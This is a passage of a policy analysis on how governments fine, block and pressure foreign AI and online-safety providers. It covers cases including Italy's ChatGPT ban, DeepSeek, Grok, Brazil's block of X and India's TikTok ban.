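Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model at 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds documents, gives misleading answers, blocks an evaluation or disobeys an order under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower figure for refusing information or access, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but that figure comes from Article 99, which applies to companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems. If the fine for withholding information were lower than the fine for a safety breach, a provider would have a financial reason to withhold evidence of a breach.

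The AI Act's two limits on fines, €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The table compares the maximum fine under four laws for a company with €300 billion in turnover, roughly the scale of Google's parent Alphabet, and for two much smaller companies.

| Law | Maximum fine | Turnover of €300 billion | Turnover of €1 billion | Turnover of €20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
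| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €9 billion | €30 million | €15 million |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | €18 billion | €60 million | €1.2 million |
| GDPR, most serious breaches | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | €12 billion | €40 million | €20 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% or £18 million, whichever is higher | €30 billion | €100 million | £18 million |

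The AI Act's maximum fine for the smallest company is three-quarters of its annual revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to go that high. Fines on large companies have also been far below the legal maximums. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, imposed on X in December 2025, was €120 million.

Basing fines on worldwide turnover prevents a provider from treating a small country's penalty as a minor expense. But the combined fines can become excessive if many countries use this method. Fifty fines of 3 per cent for the same fault in the same model would total one and a half times the provider's annual turnover. A government that claims jurisdiction through its own users could avoid this by basing the fine on local turnover, or by deducting what the provider has already paid elsewhere for the same breach.

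### Why foreign courts will not collect

A fine is easy to collect from a company with property in the country. The regulator gets a court judgment and, if necessary, sends bailiffs. The EU treaties make Commission fines enforceable through the national courts of every member state, so the Commission could pursue a provider's bank account in Dublin or its office lease in Munich.

If all the company's property is abroad, the regulator needs a foreign court's help and will probably not get it. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." British courts also refuse to enforce foreign tax claims. An English company that supplied Delhi with electricity sold its business to the Indian government in 1947 and moved the proceeds to England. India claimed tax on the sale, but in 1955 the House of Lords refused to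 let it collect from the company's assets.

The usual justification is that a fine or a tax is an act of government power, so a judge who enforced a foreign one would be helping another government exercise its power in the judge's own country. Judges also do not want to decide which foreign governments deserve their help. If an American court collected Britain's fines for failing to protect children, it would need a reason to refuse to collect fines that another country imposed for insulting its president.

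American courts treat ordinary debts and compensation differently from fines. They will often enforce a British judgment ordering one company to pay another, because the money goes to the injured party and not to the state. A country could therefore let residents sue a provider for harm its chatbot caused them, and some of those judgments might be enforceable abroad. Such lawsuits would help least where the harm came from something the chatbot said, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that conflict with the US Constitution's protection of speech.

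Governments can also agree to collect payments on each other's behalf. Many have agreed to do this for taxes under an international convention, though the United States opted out of the collection provisions. No comparable agreement covers fines under AI or online safety laws.

### 4chan and Clearview

The dispute between Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the American message board 4chan shows how little a large user base can help a regulator collect fines. 4chan had told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7 per cent of its users were British, which would be about 1.4 million people. Ofcom relied on these figures to decide that the Online Safety Act applied, according to the court ruling quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). In April 2025 Ofcom demanded the assessment of illegal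 content that the Act requires. 4chan said that Ofcom had not served its papers properly and that the First Amendment protected the site.

Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, reports that Ofcom fined 4chan £520,000 in 2026 over age checks, the missing risk assessment and the site's terms of service. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom is part of the British state and American law gives it immunity from such suits.

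4chan lost the case, but Ofcom probably cannot make it pay. The judge observed that 4chan has no presence outside the United States, so Ofcom would have to collect there, and that "American courts are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments". The remark does not bind other courts, and the person best known for publicising it is 4chan's own lawyer, Byrne, who quotes it in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026). Still, it accurately states a very old rule. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that Byrne sent an AI-generated picture of a hamster in reply when Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000.

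Other providers besides 4chan had also not paid their fines. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, wrote in a letter to a House of Lords committee that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that amount.

Some providers that don't pay still change their behaviour. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the nine non-payers had blocked British visitors, while three were carrying on as before. If the aim is to protect British children, an age check matters more than a fine. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and announced that the site had since introduced the checks.

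Griffiths also explains that Ofcom started with small, risky services, most of them based overseas, and expects larger companies to pay fines because they usually have British assets. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies challenged Ofcom's demands for data in a British court and lost. Their behaviour so far supports Griffiths's view, since companies that could safely ignore the regulator would not need to take it to court.

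Regulators have found it as hard to collect fines from Clearview AI as from 4chan. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not obeyed its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total almost €96 million, and Clearview, which has no office in the EU, has not paid them. Britain's £7.5 million fine is still before the Court of Appeal.

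The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Managers who want to travel to Europe have something to lose from such actions, though those who never visit may not care.

### What a country can seize

The main AI providers are easier targets than Clearview or 4chan because they sell to the public and to local businesses. If a foreign provider has a subsidiary in the country, a court can enforce the fine against its shares in that subsidiary. If a local bank pays the provider €200,000 a month for its customer assistant, a court may be able to order the bank to pay the state instead until the fine is settled. A court could similarly intercept subscription payments that pass through a local company.

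These sums limit what a small country can collect. If 5 per cent of its 400,000 chatbot users pay €20 a month, the provider earns €4.8 million a year there. The country might be able to collect a fine of €3 million but not one of €300 million, whatever the statute allows, and the provider could stop selling subscriptions before the court acted. If a chatbot is free and carries no local advertising, there are no local payments to intercept.

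Governments sometimes collect a company's fines from related companies. In September 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court took about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) from Brazilian accounts to pay fines that X owed. Most of the money belonged to Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. The method worked, but Starlink is a separate company with other shareholders, and it had not broken the rules that X was fined for breaking. Foreign firms may keep less money in a country whose courts use one company's account to cover another's debts.

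A fairer method is to secure the money before there is a dispute. Shipowners can be as hard to track down as website operators, so an international convention requires large oil tankers to carry insurance against pollution damage. Member countries must check that tankers entering their ports have this insurance, and victims of a spill can claim directly from the insurer. A country could likewise require a bank guarantee from any foreign provider that sells AI services to its residents. A flat guarantee of €5 million would be trivial for OpenAI but would shut out a small company in Seoul, so the amount would have to rise with the provider's local revenue.

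## Removing apps and blocking services

A government that cannot collect a fine from a foreign AI provider may still be able to cut the provider off from users in the country. It can order companies under its jurisdiction, such as app stores and internet service providers, to remove the provider's app or block its service. Governments used this method on social networks for years before they tried it on chatbots.

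### Four places to cut access

Apple and Google run a separate app store for each country, so they can remove an app in Germany and keep offering it in France. Removal stops new downloads and updates, but the app stays on phones that already have it, and the website still works. Christakis and Raj record that when DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian stores in January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator found that the website was still open and that registered users could still use the service. South Koreans who already had the app also kept access after DeepSeek withdrew it from stores there that February. The effect of removal grows over time, because an app without updates slowly stops working as phone software changes.

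An order for internet providers to block a service covers its website as well as its app. The cheapest way to comply is through the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the numerical address of a computer. The internet provider's servers stop giving out the address, but customers can get round this in a few minutes by switching to another company's servers. The internet provider can instead refuse to carry traffic to the address, but unrelated websites often share that address and get blocked too. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends a person's traffic through a computer in another country, gets round both methods unless the government also blocks VPNs.

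Banks and card companies can refuse to process payments to a provider, as a 2006 law requires American ones to do for illegal gambling sites. That ends subscriptions but doesn't block a free version. If 5 per cent of a chatbot's users pay for it, the other 95 per cent may notice no change.

If a provider rents its computers from a cloud company, a government can stop the service entirely by ordering that company to stop hosting it. Few countries can use this method, because the machines serving their residents are often abroad. Portugal, for example, could order an American cloud company with a Portuguese office to block Portuguese traffic, but an order to stop hosting the model altogether would also cut off users in every other country.

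| Who must obey | What the order stops | What residents can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | New downloads and updates in that country | Installed copies and the website |
| Internet providers | Ordinary connections to the app and website | The service through a VPN |
| Banks and card companies | Subscriptions and other local payments | The free version |
| Cloud hosts | The service itself, if it has nowhere else to run | Copies of the model on other companies' machines |

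To stop residents from using the model through a local bank's assistant, the government has to give the bank an order too. None of these orders affects an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### India's 59 apps

On 29 June 2020, India's technology ministry blocked 59 apps linked to China, including TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. Two weeks earlier, 20 Indian soldiers had died in a border clash with Chinese troops. The ministry relied on section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000, which permits blocking to protect national security and public order. It said the apps were sending Indians' data abroad without permission. Apple and Google removed the apps, internet providers blocked them, and TikTok stopped serving its roughly 200 million Indian users.

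The ministry sent the companies questions about their data practices but did not publish what they would have to do to return. It made the ban permanent in January 2021, and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, then laid off most of its Indian staff. Instagram had launched its own short-video feature in India nine days after the ban began.

India banned TikTok even though it was the app's largest market outside China, with 200 million users. Many of them could move to a similar app within days, which made the ban easier for the public to accept. The case provides little evidence about whether a block can improve a company's conduct, because TikTok had no published standard to meet.

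### Brazil's block of X

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to suspend accounts that he was investigating for attacks on democratic institutions. X refused, left its fines unpaid and closed its Brazilian office. On 30 August 2024, he suspended X in Brazil until it obeyed his orders, paid the fines and named a legal representative, as Brazilian law requires of foreign companies. He also based the suspension on the Marco Civil, the country's internet law, and a panel of five justices upheld it unanimously.

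Moraes told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps as well, but withdrew that instruction within hours. He kept a fine of 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X.

The block failed briefly on 18 September. X had started sending its traffic through Cloudflare, which serves many other websites, so internet providers could not block the new addresses without blocking those sites too. Cloudflare helped the authorities separate X's traffic, and the block resumed. X then suspended the accounts, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais. Brazilians regained access on 8 October, 39 days after the order.

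X's reversal in Brazil is the best evidence that losing a large national audience can make a company comply, since its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly refused to. The block was not the only pressure on him, because the court had also taken money from local accounts. X gave in to orders to suspend political accounts, which is why critics call the case censorship. The US government later cited Moraes's orders when it imposed measures on Brazil.

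### The American law on TikTok

In April 2024 the US Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. A company that kept serving it could be fined up to $5,000 for each American user who got access as a result, but users themselves faced no penalty. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States, so an app store that kept serving all of them could in theory owe $850 billion, which gave app stores a strong reason to remove the app.

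Congress named TikTok in the law, and the president can extend the ban to other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea after a public notice and a report to Congress. An app qualifies only if it had more than a million monthly users in at least two of the previous three months and lets people post content that other users can see. The posting requirement would probably exclude a chatbot whose conversations are private, so a government that copied the law for AI services would need to define the covered apps differently.

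The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that it burdened free speech, but found it justified by the government's interest in keeping the data of 170 million Americans from China. They noted that the law did not target what people said on TikTok and that it allowed the app to continue under a new owner.

TikTok shut itself down on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google restored the app only on 13 February, once the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Congress had allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, but Trump put off enforcement for a year.

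The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15 per cent of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. The threat to the app stores helped to force a change of ownership, but the change came a year late and after the president had declined to carry out the threat.

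### Berlin asks the app stores to judge DeepSeek

Berlin's privacy regulator, Meike Kamp, turned to the app stores after DeepSeek ignored her May 2025 request about data sent to China. The Edge Singapore reported that she could have fined the company but decided against it. DeepSeek might not have paid a fine, just as Clearview has not paid its fines.

On 27 June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The notices relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal material to the company that hosts it. The company must review the notice promptly but does not have to agree. The commissioner argued that DeepSeek had broken Article 46(1) of the GDPR, because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate and DeepSeek had not shown that it protected users' data in some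 other way.

Both stores refused to block the app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection planned to use the stores' own complaints procedure next, and after that perhaps an out-of-court settlement body, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The Act does not let such a body impose a binding decision, so the stores could still refuse.

Christakis and Raj think Berlin chose the wrong legal ground. They cite guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators under which a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not "transferring" it, so Article 46 does not apply. Other duties, such as keeping the data secure, still do. Berlin did say in its press release that DeepSeek passes the data on to Chinese processors, which may answer the objection. Even so, Berlin was asking two app stores to decide a legal question on which specialists can disagree.

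### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In the first days of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia announced a temporary block on Grok on 10 January (Ang 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). The legal basis was a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services (VOI, *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*).

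Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. Its communications regulator had sent X a notice on 3 January and xAI another on 8 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* records that these notices required technical controls and content moderation under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. Yusof (2026) reported in *MCMC temporarily restricts Grok* that the regulator had publicly said the block would last until effective safeguards were in place to protect women and children.

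Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after twelve days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) describes a meeting with X two days earlier and the regulator's statement that X had confirmed installing the required measures. Indonesia lifted its ban after about three weeks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). It asked for more than Malaysia did, requiring X to submit a written commitment listing its safeguards. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that the ministry made Grok's return conditional and would keep testing the safeguards and cut access again if X broke its commitment.

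X had reasons besides the blocks to change Grok. It announced limits on editing pictures of real people in mid-January, while both blocks were in force, but regulators in Britain, California and the EU also opened investigations that month. The blocks also left a large gap, because Grok runs inside X as well as on its own site, and X stayed open in both countries. The blocks probably added to the pressure on X, but nobody can say how it would have behaved without them.

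### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is the best place to study the effects of a block. Its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI itself then shut Italian users out. ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), but stayed available in neighbouring countries, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere, before and after the block.

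Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban.

"Output" here meant releases, which are finished versions of a program. On a typical day, about 24 in every 1,000 developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban cut that number by about 12. Broader measures of these developers' coding did not change significantly, and no measure changed significantly among developers who listed no organisation. Releases returned to normal by the third working day.

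The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on how much code Italians produced, but less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban. They favour the explanation that ChatGPT often produced faulty code in early 2023 and beginners were slow to spot the faults, though they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

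A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. When developers lost ChatGPT, their output fell by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Reviewing and discussing each other's work rose by 9.6 per cent once access returned. Beginners' output benefited most from having ChatGPT, the opposite of the earlier result.

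The longer window is the better guide to a month-long ban, since losing a tool may take weeks to affect a programmer's work, but it also leaves more time for something else to change in one country and not the others. Together, the studies suggest a modest loss for programmers in 2023 and do not support using the 50 per cent figure as a measure of all coding. ChatGPT was then four months old, and GitHub's own coding assistant was still available. People rely on these models much more now, so blocking a leading one would probably cause a larger loss.

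The ban also affected financial markets. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened, which makes trading more expensive. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, an earlier version of the research estimated that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 per cent during the ban. Investors did not know that the ban would last only four weeks, so that figure partly reflects fear that it would continue.

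### How many people got round it

Italians started looking for a way round the ban at once. Google rates how often people search for a topic on a relative scale from 0 to 100. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than they would have been without it, and that they averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent. Not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and the researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, so we don't know what share of ChatGPT's Italian users regained access.

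Scientists in countries that OpenAI does not serve, such as China and Russia, seem to have gained access to ChatGPT easily. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise features of ChatGPT's writing style, such as frequent use of the word "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6 per cent of them, and use was 7.7 per cent higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. The gap existed before any major Chinese chatbot was open to the public.

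More than 80 per cent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, where scientists have a strong reason to want help with English. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use in the restricted ones. The restrictions were mainly OpenAI's own, and researchers are unusually determined users. A twelve-year-old who wants to try a new app may well give up if it's missing from the app store. A block can therefore do a fair amount to keep children away from a badly designed chatbot, but very little to stop someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack.

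### Who pays for a block

In a small country, a block meant to hurt the provider mostly hurts residents. If a chatbot's 400,000 local users bring in €4.8 million a year, a four-week block would cost the provider about €370,000 in subscriptions, or 92 cents for each person who loses the service. Most of those people pay nothing and cost money to serve, so the provider might save money by losing them.

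The loss is also uneven among residents. A large company can usually switch to another model or reach the same one through a foreign office. A freelance translator who relies on one chatbot cannot do either so easily. In Italy, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares grew most for companies with few institutional investors and little analyst coverage, whose shareholders had the fewest other sources of information.

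Blocking a service benefits its competitors. Instagram and YouTube picked up much of TikTok's Indian audience, and Christakis and Raj argue that restricting DeepSeek in Europe has made room for American providers. A government should therefore expect a service's rivals to encourage it to block that service.

### Censorship, proportion and private judges

Civil liberties groups object that a blocking system built for one purpose will be used for other purposes. Section 233, which Malaysia used to protect women and children from Grok, also covers "offensive" content, and Malaysian authorities have used it against people who criticised the government. India's blocking rules require officials to keep requests confidential, so the public often cannot learn why a site was blocked.

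Governments can reply that without blocking, residents are unprotected whenever a provider ignores the government, and that fake sexual images of children do not express opinions. That is a good answer for Grok's images, but it does not justify later blocks under the same powers. The law itself must therefore require an independent court to approve any block and the government to publish its reasons.

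Blocks also tend to affect more than their target. In 2009 a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites to stop one website hosted there that insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The order also blocked an unrelated academic site run by Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression, partly because the Turkish court had not considered whether a narrower measure would work.

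The problem with Grok was its photo editing, but the blocks also cut off people who used it for other tasks, such as translating a letter. A narrower order would have required xAI to switch off photo editing in Malaysia. Only xAI could have done this, because internet providers see encrypted traffic and cannot tell a photo-editing request from a translation request. The regulator had in effect tried this first with its two notices. The block came eight days after the first notice, which seems fair when new victims were appearing every day but would be much too short for a dispute about paperwork.

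Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting scholar who studied the Italian ban, complained that the regulator had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials" (WashU, 2023). He wants a cost-benefit analysis before any such decision. An emergency may not leave time for one, but the lack of one is hard to defend once a block has lasted a month.

The Berlin notices raise a different problem because they leave a private company to decide whether another company has broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that Apple and Google could become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of privacy disputes, and that an app might be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. A store may remove too much if it fears liability, or too little because Apple and Google earn money from apps and Google has its own chatbot to promote.

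The notices gave users in Germany neither protection nor a court ruling, though defenders can say that they left DeepSeek's app in place while the law was uncertain and that the Berlin regulator lost nothing by asking. A binding order would have been better, because the stores could have either obeyed it or challenged it in court, where a judge would have answered the question about Article 46. American app stores never had to decide whether TikTok was dangerous, because Congress had already done so.

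### Blocks with a time limit and conditions

The Digital Services Act contains a model for a narrower block. Under Article 51, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to a service temporarily, but only when its other powers have failed and the breach is causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The regulator must first give those affected at least two weeks to comment. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can allow extensions of the same length, up to a maximum number it sets.

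A four-week block ends unless the regulator persuades a judge that the danger remains, whereas India's ban continues until the government ends it. Users can plan for a month's interruption, and a business can postpone work instead of moving it to another model. Published conditions also help a court judge the block, because it can check whether each condition relates to the harm. A demand that Grok stop producing sexual images of real people would easily pass that test, but a demand that it also remove criticism of a minister would clearly fail.

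A provider may be able to wait out a time-limited block. If meeting the conditions costs €5 million and four weeks of absence costs €370,000, the provider may prefer to stay away and see whether the regulator returns to court. A time limit that protects residents therefore also reduces the pressure on the provider. Indonesia keeps some pressure on X after restoring access, because the ministry can block Grok again if X breaks its commitments.

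Conditions for lifting a block work best when outsiders can check them. Indonesian officials can test Grok's safeguards by giving it a few hundred photographs and asking for the forbidden images. They cannot use such a test to check whether a company has secured its model's weights against theft, so to lift a block imposed over that kind of duty, they would have to rely on the word of the provider or of an auditor with access to its systems.

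## Whether a provider complies, adapts its product or leaves

A foreign provider that receives a safety order can comply with it, defy it and keep serving the country, or leave. A government can roughly estimate which option will be most profitable for the provider before issuing the order.

### A calculation with five numbers

Let V be the provider's yearly profit in the country before it spends anything on the order. C is the yearly cost of complying, F is the fine, and p is the chance that the regulator collects it. If the government blocks the service, the provider loses a share q of V. Complying is then worth V − C, defying is worth V(1 − q) − pF, and leaving is worth about zero.

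Here are the results for two invented countries, one with a large market and one with a small one.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the market, V | €2,000 million | €30 million |
| Cost of complying, C | €150 million | €40 million |
| Fine, F | €600 million | €15 million |
| Chance of collecting it, p | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Share of V lost to a block, q | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Comply: V − C | €1,850 million | −€10 million |
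| Defy: V(1 − q) − pF | €520 million | €19.5 million |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Comply | Defy |

A provider that intends to stay should comply when the cost of compliance, C, is less than the amount it expects to lose from the block and the fine, qV + pF. Compliance would cost €150 million in country A, well below the expected loss of €1,480 million, but in country B it would cost €40 million, which is more than the expected loss of €10.5 million.

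Country A could secure compliance without a block. If q were zero, defying the order would be worth €1,520 million to the provider, still less than complying. But if the provider also kept its money out of the government's reach, so that p fell to 0.1, defying would be worth €1,940 million and the provider would ignore the order. A big market therefore doesn't guarantee compliance unless the government can collect its fines or block the service.

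Country B has a harder problem, because tougher enforcement alone would drive the provider out. If the country blocked 95 per cent of use, the provider would gain nothing by defying the rules but would still lose €10 million by complying, so it would leave. The country would do better to make compliance cheaper. If it accepted the risk assessment that the provider already writes for the EU, and the compliance cost C fell to €8 million, the provider would gain €22 million by complying, more than it would by defying. Ten countries like B could also agree on one assessment. If it cost €45 million for all ten, the provider would gain €255 million by complying and €195 million by defying.

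In practice nobody knows p or q in advance, and some owners care about more than profit, as Elon Musk did when he let Brazil block X before giving in. A provider also has to consider that obeying country B may encourage thirty more countries to send their own orders, which would make complying cost more than it does in B alone.

### What a free user is worth

The number of users is a poor guide to V when most of them pay nothing. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, later fined OpenAI €15 million. LBC's *Italy’s privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT violations over personal data* quotes OpenAI as complaining that the fine was "nearly 20 times" its Italian revenue in the relevant period. That implies revenue of a little over €750,000, or about 42 cents a user.

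OpenAI had a motive to stress how little it earned, and it had only started selling subscriptions that February. Its figure presumably covers the four months between ChatGPT's launch and the Italian ban. Tripled to cover a full year, it is still only about €1.25 a user. In the hypothetical country where 5 per cent of 400,000 users pay €20 a month, average revenue is €12 a user per year. At these two rates, 400,000 users could bring in €500,000 or €4.8 million a year, before subtracting the cost of answering their questions.

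Users who pay nothing can still be valuable to a provider. Some will subscribe later, their conversations may help to train the next model, and a provider that leaves hands them to a rival. Advertising, which OpenAI brought to Europe in August 2026, makes users who never pay more valuable. A few business customers can matter more than all of these users. A bank that pays €200,000 a month for its customer assistant brings in as much as 10,000 subscribers at €20, but it may not appear in a user count.

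A government trying to estimate V should therefore ask for the provider's local revenue as well as its user numbers, including sales to businesses.

### OpenAI in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names and partial card details of some subscribers. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the order that led OpenAI to block Italian users for four weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023).

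On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return, which are listed in its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven. Among other things, it had to explain how it trained its models on people's data, let people object to this, correct or delete false statements about them, and ask users their age. The other two, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign, were due in May.

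OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. The Garante lifted its block and Italians regained access to ChatGPT the same day, although OpenAI had not fully complied. The company was still researching how to correct false statements, and offered people a form for sending their requests. The Garante had wanted an age gate that turned away everyone under 18, but OpenAI let in users aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that they had a parent's consent.

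The publicity campaign caused more trouble than the privacy changes. The Garante wanted it to run on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI instead gave a newspaper interview, placed notices in two papers and put up a web page, all without asking the Garante. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Of this, €5.68 million was for the campaign, €9 million was for OpenAI's handling of training data, its privacy notices and the lack of age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the bug.

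OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The company has so far paid nothing for its conduct in 2023. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the judges never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The company's Irish subsidiary had become its officially recognised European base in February 2024, nine months before the decision, so the case belonged to the Irish regulator, which may still take it up.

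OpenAI changed ChatGPT because of the block rather than the fine, since it had made the changes eighteen months before the Garante decided on a penalty. Théodore Christakis, a law professor, makes the same point in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and thinks OpenAI would not have made the changes voluntarily.

Italy's market alone can hardly explain why OpenAI worked to satisfy the country's regulator. If its Italian revenue was under €1 million, the lawyers and engineers probably cost more than it earned there. But the same privacy law applied throughout the EU, and regulators in Spain, France, Germany and Poland were opening investigations. OpenAI could expect that whatever satisfied Italy would also help it in those countries. When many countries share a rule, V is closer to the value of the whole group than to the value of the country that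 acts first.

### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was topping app-store charts, the Garante asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it kept them. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). On 30 January the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data.

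OpenAI had used a similar excuse. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the company told the Garante it had not targeted Italy when it launched ChatGPT, which was available only in English. But OpenAI said this in 2024 to reduce its penalty, long after it had changed the service, whereas DeepSeek said it to avoid the law altogether while its website was still serving Italians who had registered.

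The Garante also told OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, how to get its ban lifted. OpenAI received a list of conditions within two weeks. The DeepSeek order listed the company's breaches and called the ban "definitive", although the investigation was still going on. Some of the breaches were easy to fix, such as having a privacy policy only in English, but storing Italians' data in China was harder to fix.

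DeepSeek made some of the easier changes. Two weeks after the Italian ban, it added a European section to its privacy policy, and after the Greek order in May it appointed an EU representative. Christakis described the ban as continuing in March 2026, more than a year after it began. But DeepSeek kept some Italian users, since another Italian authority spent most of 2025 investigating how it warned them about errors.

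### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, the day after the Italian ban. It had to use email because the company had no representative in the country. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it followed the regulator's recommendation and withdrew its product from Korean app stores.

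The Commission then carried out what it calls a preliminary inspection. It planned to encourage DeepSeek to fix problems during the inspection, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. On 17 March the company gave users a way to keep their prompts out of its training data, and on 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It also added an age check, and on 10 April it stopped sending the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance.

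On 24 April, the Commission published findings that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). The Commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had passed on. If the company refused, the Commission could open a formal investigation (Lee, *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, 2025).

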